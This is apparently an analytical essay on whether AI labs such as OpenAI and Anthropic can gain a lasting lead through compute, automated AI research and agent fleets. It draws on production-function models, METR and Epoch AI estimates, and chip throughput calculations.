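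xAI shows how much ground remains even after a very fast start. It had its first 100,000 chips running within months of leasing a factory in 2024, and at the end of 2025 it still had only 35 percent of OpenAI's compute.

According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI made this argument to investors in an April 2026 memo that presented its capacity as an advantage over Anthropic. The memo cited analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that Anthropic might have released its Mythos model to only a few partner companies because it lacked the compute to offer it more widely. Anthropic responded by pointing to its new agreement with Google and Broadcom, which would bring no chips before 2027.

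OpenAI's forecasts imply that its lead will last, though it had an obvious interest in forecasting this. It told investors that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, while it expected to have more than 10 GW that year. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW, it will have 1.5 to 1.7 times Anthropic's capacity, compared with about 1.4 times at the end of 2025. But Anthropic grew faster during 2025. By Epoch AI's central estimates, its compute grew 5.7-fold and OpenAI's 4.5-fold, which reduced OpenAI's advantage in H100e from 1.8 to 1.5 times. At that pace, Anthropic would catch up in the middle of 2027.

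An established challenger that ordered early can catch up with the leader in a few years, but a newcomer has almost no chance of doing so. Long lead times therefore protect companies with large orders from newcomers more than they protect the leader from the other companies in that group.

They also protect a company's hold on its chips better than its hold on its customers. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had overtaken OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had more compute. OpenAI's larger stock let it take on customers whom Anthropic had to turn away or ration that spring. Anthropic could shorten its shortage only because SpaceX had a data center it didn't need.

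## Whether better software can replace more hardware

A company with fewer chips than its rival can still lead if its software gets more out of each chip. But researchers use chips to find better software. If they can't get more chips, they may no longer be able to test their ideas, and software progress would stall too.

### Why software research needs experiments

To find out whether a new training method is better, researchers usually have to train one model with it and one without, on the same data, and compare the results. Some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, where each test takes far more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final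 training runs took 10 percent.

AI systems could write code for experiments much faster than people can, but both the experiments and the AI systems would need chips. A company whose AI produced a thousand times as many ideas could test only the few that looked most promising. Discoveries also get harder to make, so progress without more hardware should slow once researchers use their chips as efficiently as they can.

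### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the research labor of people and AI systems together, and *Y* is the pace of software progress:

*Y* = [α × *K*^ρ + (1 − α) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with labor at the starting point, and the substitution parameter ρ sets how well one can replace the other. The two are interchangeable if ρ is 1, but a shortage of either limits output if ρ is below zero.

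Set *K*, *L* and *Y* to 1 today, give both inputs equal weight and keep the compute fixed. If ρ is −0.5, the term *L*^ρ equals 1 ÷ √*L*, which shrinks toward zero as the company adds researchers. In the limit only the compute term is left:

highest possible pace = α^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−2) = 4

Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would then make progress only four times as fast as today. The table gives the formula's results for other values of ρ, as multiples of today's pace.

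| ρ | 4 times the labor | 100 times the labor | A million times the labor | Ceiling | Ceiling if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | 1,000 | None | None |
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 109 | About 1,000 | 58 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 | 2.3 |

The value of ρ strongly affects the ceilings but has little effect on the early gains. Quadrupling the labor roughly doubles the pace, whichever row is right.

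The maximum speedup also depends on the weight given to compute. Forethought assumed equal weights in its paper on compute bottlenecks. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, though, the weight on compute should equal compute's share of that budget. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is 59 to 75 percent. With a weight of two-thirds and a ρ of −0.2, progress could be at most 7.6 times as fast as today, compared with 32 times under equal weights.

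Even without a ceiling, scarce compute can stop progress from accelerating. The feedback loop between software and research accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if ρ is zero and compute has two-thirds of the weight, adding labor alone brings only a third of the usual returns. This lowers their central estimate of *r* for language models from 1.89 to about 0.6.

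### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's replies

Researchers at Epoch AI based their case for a bottleneck on factories. They cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. This elasticity, written σ, is another way to express ρ:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 means a substitution parameter (ρ) of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

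Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper, wasn't sure how Epoch AI had arrived at a tenfold ceiling. His reconstruction gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. He reports that estimates from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times.

#### Factories may be a poor guide

Davidson doubts that any of these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, economies behave as if ρ were close to zero, perhaps because businesses gradually invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks.

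Factory data also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but talent surely matters more in research than on an assembly line.

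#### Researchers could run smaller or better experiments

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would increase the supply of both experiments and researchers, so holding *K* fixed in the formula would be wrong. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop failing ones early.

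Skeptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. More efficient algorithms don't help there, because they improve the leading models as much as the experiments. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run fewer of these near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

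This is a good argument against the view that the number of large experiments alone sets the pace, but it is less convincing for a single leading lab. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the number of large experiments OpenAI could run may have stayed about the same.

Davidson adds that a company needs only one way around the bottleneck. If large training experiments take too much compute, the company might improve the tools built around a finished model or use its AI to produce better training data.

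#### A high ceiling leaves room for a sudden lead

After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, he says, the bottleneck makes little difference until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold.

That seems too generous. With a thousand times the labor, the formula gives 10 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. Even the lower pace would bring ten years of software progress in one if the company could sustain it for the whole year. With a hundred times the labor and a ρ of −0.4, the value Epoch AI took from manufacturing, the pace would still be nearly four times today's. The bottleneck could therefore keep progress from accelerating without limit and still leave one company far ahead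 of a rival that hadn't automated its research.

### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replaced the factory data with data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

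They assume that a lab picks the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the lab's response shows how well one can replace the other. If the lab shifts so far toward compute that compute's share of the budget rises, σ is above 1 and the two are substitutes. If compute's share falls, σ is below 1 and they are complements, which is the case with a ceiling.

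Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways.

| What labor combines with | Estimated σ | Standard error | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labor can replace compute, with no ceiling |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | Extra labor is useless without more large experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

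The results are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A given amount of calculation became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the leading models grew faster than the price of compute fell. The labs also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they were buying calculations, this suggests that compute was replacing labor, since they spent more on compute as it became cheaper. If they were buying large experiments, this suggests that labor couldn't replace compute, since they spent more on experiments even as these became more expensive.

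The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same year implies that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would.

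The assumption weakens the second estimate in particular. It holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the analysis is supposed to measure that number. It also makes the analysis explain research compute per employee partly by training compute, from which Whitfill and Wu had calculated research compute in the first place. If the first estimate were right, taking training compute into account should not have changed the answer.

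So the company data do little to settle the disagreement between Davidson and the skeptics about whether small experiments are good enough. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, which is to ask research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

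### Gains that appear only at large scale

Past discoveries can also help show whether small experiments are enough. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which discoveries had reduced the compute needed to train language models. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, undid later improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most changes had each saved less than half the compute.

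They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. At the amount of compute developers used in 2017, the extrapolated advantage was about 77-fold.

Earlier research had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues can account for about 3,360-fold of it at the scale of 2023:

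352 (from LSTMs to early transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88 percent of the total, measured in doublings. For a very small model, all known improvements together give a gain of less than 100-fold.

If future discoveries follow this pattern, a company with a fixed number of chips will make slower software progress than the historical record suggests. It may also overlook the best ideas, because a method that seems mediocre in a small test could be excellent at a scale the company doesn't have enough chips to try.

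Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

If a company has 10 units of training compute, raising the quality of its algorithms from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Improving the algorithms further does not increase capability until the company gets more chips.

But they also offer a reason for optimism about fixed hardware. Labs may have found methods that suit ever larger training runs because they expected to have them. A lab that knew it would get no more chips would look for methods that suit the chips it has, as university researchers already do. No leading lab has had to try this, so there is no record of how well it would work.

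The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so the results for 2023 are a long extrapolation. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, although such models cost more to run. Much of the progress since 2023 may therefore depend less on scale than earlier progress did.

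### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also found a way to judge the feedback loop without knowing ρ. They ask how much one generation of AI helps researchers build the next. Progress accelerates without any extra hardware or staff if

returns to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The analysis measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The analysis puts the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research input had both been growing about threefold a year. The loop then sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

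The best available evidence suggests that each point adds about 9 percent to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

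Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but their conclusion depends just as much on the returns to research. They list another estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research input grew threefold, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to between 7 and 8 percent, so the loop would already sustain itself. But research input may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

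The loop could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them because AI is better at some parts of research than others. For example, if training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one, even making that step free would only halve the total cost.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, found this kind of limit when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people compete publicly. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents' first improvements cost less, but spending more than a few thousand dollars brought little further progress, at least with the agents METR tested in mid-2026.

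### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August was work that the company says Claude "leads". This doesn't mean that research was 26 percent faster. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, Claude takes time over its own tasks but also helps people with theirs.

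In a report published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3.

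METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times as fast. That is just short of double, and it is based on a single year. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval. So AI may well have doubled Anthropic's pace, but the evidence doesn't yet establish that it has, or that the faster pace will last.

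The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this drawback and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

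In informal polls on Slack, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they were right, that might be enough to pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the overall pace only doubled, so either the employees overestimated their speedup or delays elsewhere offset most of what they gained on their own tasks. METR found that researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. It reported that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

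A doubled pace of progress is almost no help in estimating ρ. If AI made researchers four times as productive, the formula with equal weights predicts that progress would be 1.8 to 2 times as fast for every value of ρ in the table. The predictions differ clearly only when research labor grows about a hundredfold.

METR found that growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, so its researchers had more and more chips for their experiments. Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up research at a company that can't get more chips.

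### How long a software lead lasts

Faster research gives a company a lead only until its rivals catch up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if other labs can easily replicate an innovation, one of them will match a breakthrough soon after it happens. The size of the lead depends on both the leader's pace and the rival's delay. If software efficiency normally grows threefold a year, then

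leader's advantage = 3^(pace × delay in years)

where a pace of 1 is the historical rate, and the rival follows the same path after the delay.

| Pace of software progress | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Twice as fast | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Four times as fast | 3-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |

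At the historical rate, a company would need to be 25 months ahead to have software ten times as efficient as its rival's. At four times that rate, it would need just over six months. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive if research accelerated, even if rivals copied new methods as quickly as they do now. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in 2025, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu).

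The leading companies don't seem to be far apart. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI both had models of similar ability on sale. Claude gained its 16 points between February 2025 and mid-September 2026 at the latest, or at least one point every five weeks. At that rate, a gap of two or three points would amount to about three months at most. But the index can rank only models that outsiders can test, and a company could be further ahead with a model it keeps to itself.

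New methods have often spread without theft. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI's researchers build on academic work, and that the transformer borrowed an important component from computer vision. Companies now publish less of what they learn, at least about what makes their research faster. McCandlish said that Anthropic removed material from the METR report partly to avoid giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

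But they may not need it. If most of Anthropic's speedup comes from using a very capable model as a research assistant, OpenAI can get much the same benefit from its own model. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in AI coding suggests it is trying to. If both companies double their pace, the gap between them will grow only if one was already ahead.

A company with much less compute would find it harder to keep up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the best methods bring their full benefit only in large training runs, so such a company could copy a method exactly and gain far less from it. This matters less between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar enough amounts of compute that methods that work at one company's scale should work at the other's.

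Secrecy could also slow the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organizations that improve their AI and share some of the results. Progress across the group can become self-accelerating even when no member could achieve this alone. A company in such a group could keep its discoveries secret and continue to use everyone else's, but if its rivals did the same, the acceleration could stop for all of them.

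## How much more work existing chips can do

A company that can't get more chips can still reassign the chips it has or get more work out of each one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference for customers, after giving research the larger share in 2024. By that estimate, OpenAI's research compute would only about double if it stopped serving customers.

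Most other labs have less to gain. Epoch AI has also broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column assumes that a dollar buys as much compute for research as for inference.

| Company | Period | Research share of compute spending | Largest possible gain in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50 percent | 2-fold |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60 percent | 1.7-fold |
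| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79 percent | 1.3-fold |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95 percent | 1.05-fold |

The doubling would cost OpenAI all its revenue from customers, which was more than $3 billion a month in 2026 and which it needs to pay for hardware it has already ordered. It also couldn't make the switch in secret, because about a billion people use its products.

Switching only part of a company's inference compute to research is more realistic. Anthropic has stopped subscribers on flat monthly plans from running OpenClaw, a popular agent program, because their agents used more compute than the plans paid for, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. A company can also move ordinary users to a smaller model. But if OpenAI freed a fifth of its inference compute through such measures, its research compute would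 grow by only 20 percent.

### How quickly chips can change jobs

OpenAI had to reassign chips quickly after August 7, 2026, when it restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure research systems because early tests suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within a week, the compute used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 percent for other models. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

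Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of that compute. In a week, OpenAI moved roughly 13 percent of the total to other models, and only about 2 percent had no replacement job. The researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. Reallocation went less smoothly in July, when OpenAI shut down and then restricted the system that ran its training environments. Reinforcement learning compute dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new rules.

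Both cases involved chips that were already doing research. Moving chips from serving customers to a large training run would probably take longer, especially if the chips are spread across many sites. Using them to run AI researchers should be easier, because that is inference, like serving customers. A server could switch from answering customers' questions to running research agents on the same day.

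A rival could switch just as quickly, which would cancel most of the advantage. Or it might do better by keeping its customers, since it could raise prices for the users the other company had abandoned and spend the money on hardware for later years.

### Which chips suit which work

A model handles a request in two stages. First the chips process the whole input at once ("prefill"), and their calculation speed limits how fast this goes. Then they produce the answer one token at a time ("decoding"). At each step they have to read the model and the stored context from memory, so memory speed usually limits this stage.

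Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long a rack of 72 Nvidia chips takes to read Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, for different numbers of users. The model takes up 500 gigabytes, which one rack can read in just under a millisecond. At each step, the rack needs only part of the model for a single user, but nearly all of it for more than about 100 users. Beyond that point, reading the model takes hardly any longer for 800 users than for 100. Running many copies side by side is therefore much cheaper per token than running one copy very fast.

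H100e is based on peak calculation speed, so it doesn't capture most of this. Epoch AI researcher Jason Li also compares chips by their memory and the links between them in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 does eight times as much agent work as its older H200, though its peak speed in 8-bit calculations is only about 2.5 times as high. A company with both chips would benefit from running agents on the GB300s and experiments on the H200s.

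Some chips are even more specialized. Groq's processors keep their memory on the chip and need no HBM. They move data at 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times as fast as an Nvidia B200, according to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. That speed suits decoding, but the chips would be poor substitutes for GPUs in training.

### A million H100e as AI workers

Epoch AI's throughput figures make it possible to estimate how many AI workers a large fleet could run at once. They cover the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. At about 2.5 H100e each, a fleet of 1 million H100e would have 400,000 of these chips, or 11.8 percent of the total. The calculation assumes that every chip runs Kimi K2.6 around the clock and that each agent produces 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users find acceptable:

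simultaneous agents = output tokens per second ÷ 35

The result depends on how much text an agent reads for every 1,000 tokens it writes. The last two columns show how many tasks the fleet could finish if each took 100,000 or 1 million output tokens.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous agents | Tasks a day at 100,000 tokens | Tasks a day at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
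| 8,000 tokens | 2.4 billion | 67 million | 2 billion | 200 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 710 million | 20 million | 610 million | 61 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 59 million | 1.7 million | 51 million | 5.1 million |

If each task takes ten times as many tokens, the number of agents stays the same, but each agent needs about eight hours per task instead of 48 minutes, so the fleet finishes a tenth as many tasks. That number falls further if longer tasks also require agents to keep track of more text. Going from the middle row at 100,000 tokens to the bottom row at 1 million cuts the number of finished tasks by a factor of 120. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, while a real agent can store and reuse text it has already processed.

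The middle row, which is typical of coding agents, gives 50 agents per chip. Nvidia's own figure for the GB300 is 57.5, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Nvidia says that test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told The Star (*More more more tech workers max out their AI use*, 2026) that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. An agent in the middle row would use 550 million, counting both input and output.

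The number of agents a fleet can run depends heavily on the type of chip. Nvidia puts the H200 at 1.4 agents per chip, so a million H200s, or about 1 million H100e, would run 1.4 million agents, while the same H100e of newer chips would run more than 20 million. Nvidia has an incentive to make its older chips look worse, however. Epoch AI puts the difference per chip at eightfold, which would make the gap about threefold for the same H100e.

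Top models also need far more computing power than Kimi K2.6. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could support. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, but agents using the most capable models could match only 140 million to 700 million, or 11 to 57 times fewer. If Kimi K2.6 needs about as much computing power as DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 million H100e could run between 350,000 and 1.8 million agents on a top model.

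Each of these agents would write about 3 million tokens a day, six times what Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's daily work. By their definition, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could run 4 million to 19 million AI researchers. The top of that range is just under their central estimate of 20 million. The two estimates use different data, which makes their closeness somewhat reassuring, but both assume that the chips do nothing else.

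### What more inference buys

A company can use extra inference to let a model reason for longer about one problem, have it try the same problem many times, or split the work among many copies of it.

Running more copies of a model doesn't make a single chain of reasoning finish sooner, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 35 tokens a second, 10 million tokens of reasoning take more than three days. Each token can also take more computation as the reasoning gets longer. Epoch AI found that the delay before GPT-5.6 starts to answer grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the input makes the delay about four times as long. For Claude Opus 5, the delay grew almost in proportion to the input length.

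Repeated attempts can be made at the same time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*Research acceleration* (2026), a later OpenAI report in the same series, estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If repeated attempts at a task are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 82 percent with four attempts and 99 percent with ten. But the 35 percent could also mean that agents always succeed at about a third of the tasks and never at the others, in which case further attempts would gain nothing. The actual benefit must lie somewhere between these cases. Someone also has to recognize which attempt worked, which is easy when the goal is faster code but much harder when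 it is a good research idea.

The evidence on large groups of copies is mostly discouraging. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, futurist Ramez Naam compared experiments on groups of agents with the models that predict an intelligence explosion. He concluded that adding agents speeds up work but does much less to help them solve harder problems, and that this second benefit may stop altogether. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested groups on a game in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller groups had too little information, and larger ones split into camps that reinforced their own answers.

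The flag game is a poor model of a research lab, where most tasks don't require everyone to agree. Naam admits that there is little experimental data, and his comparison at a billion agents extrapolates from experiments with far fewer. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, mentions a possible counterexample. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Finishing AI research sooner would also be enough to give a company a sudden lead. METR's test of agents on training speed is evidence against such a lead, since the agents made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

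The returns also depend on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks writing code for its inference systems. A company could therefore hand most of its monitoring to thousands of copies of an agent now, but it would get much less help with inference code, which determines how many copies its chips can run.

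### Newer chips or better software

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while compute grew only 2.6-fold. The ratio suggests that each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

None of that 4.6-fold gain in capacity came from better software on chips already installed. Li combined chip sales with a hardware index, which rates how many agents each chip could serve if the software used it well. The index's workload has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press account. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB200 and GB300, provided about 73 percent of the world's capacity for this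 work but only 50 percent of the world's compute. Allowing for uncertainty about chip sales, capacity grew between 4.2-fold and 5.1-fold.

A company that received no new chips that year would have gained nothing by this measure. More than three-quarters of the capacity at the end of the period came from chips sold during the year, and those chips needed the same fabs, memory makers and data centers as any others. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Moving from the H200 to the GB300 increased capacity per chip by a factor of eight, but the next move, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, should increase it by a factor of about 2.2. Nvidia advertises up to 30 times the output per megawatt for Rubin, but that figure is for 160 tokens a second per user, a speed that puts the older chip at a disadvantage.

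Better software can still get more work out of installed chips. Epoch AI compared its calculations for Kimi with hardware tests and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their peak calculation speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. Perfect software would therefore multiply output by at most about 1.5 where calculation speed is the limit and 3.3 where memory speed is. On the newer Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the output Epoch AI predicted with its index, so its output could roughly double.

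Engineers already have several ways to close the gap:

- **Overlapping the two stages.** While the chips wait for memory during decoding, they can start calculating the next users' input. On Epoch AI's figures for short requests, this raises output by up to two-thirds.
- **Speculative decoding.** A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which raises total output 1.6 to 2 times.
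- **Storing old context elsewhere.** Long conversations fill up the HBM, so servers can move part of the stored text to ordinary memory or disks. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* stresses that they have to do this efficiently.

Epoch AI thinks most large providers already use speculative decoding, so a leading lab can't count on that gain again. These methods also wouldn't give the lab much of a lead, since its rivals' engineers know them too.

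The larger gains come from smaller models that do the same work. Prices for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so Tadepalli's estimate of 3.2-fold a year, which adjusts for cheaper hardware, is a better guide to how much more work the same chips could do. At that rate, a company whose rivals made no progress would need two years to get ten times as much work from its chips.

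### How long agent use can keep doubling

OpenAI can at most double the share of its compute that goes to research, but the part of that research compute that runs AI agents started very small. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization together worked fewer hours than its people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Epoch AI found in October that the researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

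| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 | Growth from September to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $600 | $2,400 | 62 percent |
| 90th percentile | $7,000 | $23,000 | 105 percent |

The median hardly changed between June and early July, then roughly quadrupled by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that researchers had just gained access to Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

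On a fixed fleet, the doubling has to stop when the agents run out of chips:

months left = log₂(share of the fleet agents could use ÷ share they use now) × months per doubling

OpenAI doesn't publish the share of its compute that agents now use, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If half the researchers use at least $2,400 a day and a tenth use at least $23,000, the average is at least $3,260. Suppose there are 2,000 researchers and, as Epoch AI guesses, OpenAI charges customers about twice what the computing costs. The agents would then cost OpenAI at least $3.3 million a day, or 2.4 percent of the $137 million a day it planned to spend on compute in 2026.

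If research still gets half the fleet, agents could grow about 20-fold before they used all of that half. With monthly doubling, that would take a little over four months. Even at the median researcher's slower October growth rate, it would take just over six. If agents already use five times the minimum assumed here, monthly doubling would fill the research half in only two months.

Long before then, agents would be taking chips from the experiments they are supposed to help with. In August, OpenAI's researchers were already running a record number of experiments per person. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep their agents for three months. The question was about losing all the agents, so the answer doesn't show whether another thousand agents would be worth more than another experiment.

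A company may run out of staff time to supervise AI agents before it runs out of chips. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed someone to step in at least once, and a researcher can supervise only so many agents. If agents learn to work unsupervised, a company could multiply its AI workforce 20-fold in a few months without new chips, much faster than it could get more hardware. After that, at Tadepalli's rate, the work the same chips can do would double about every seven months.
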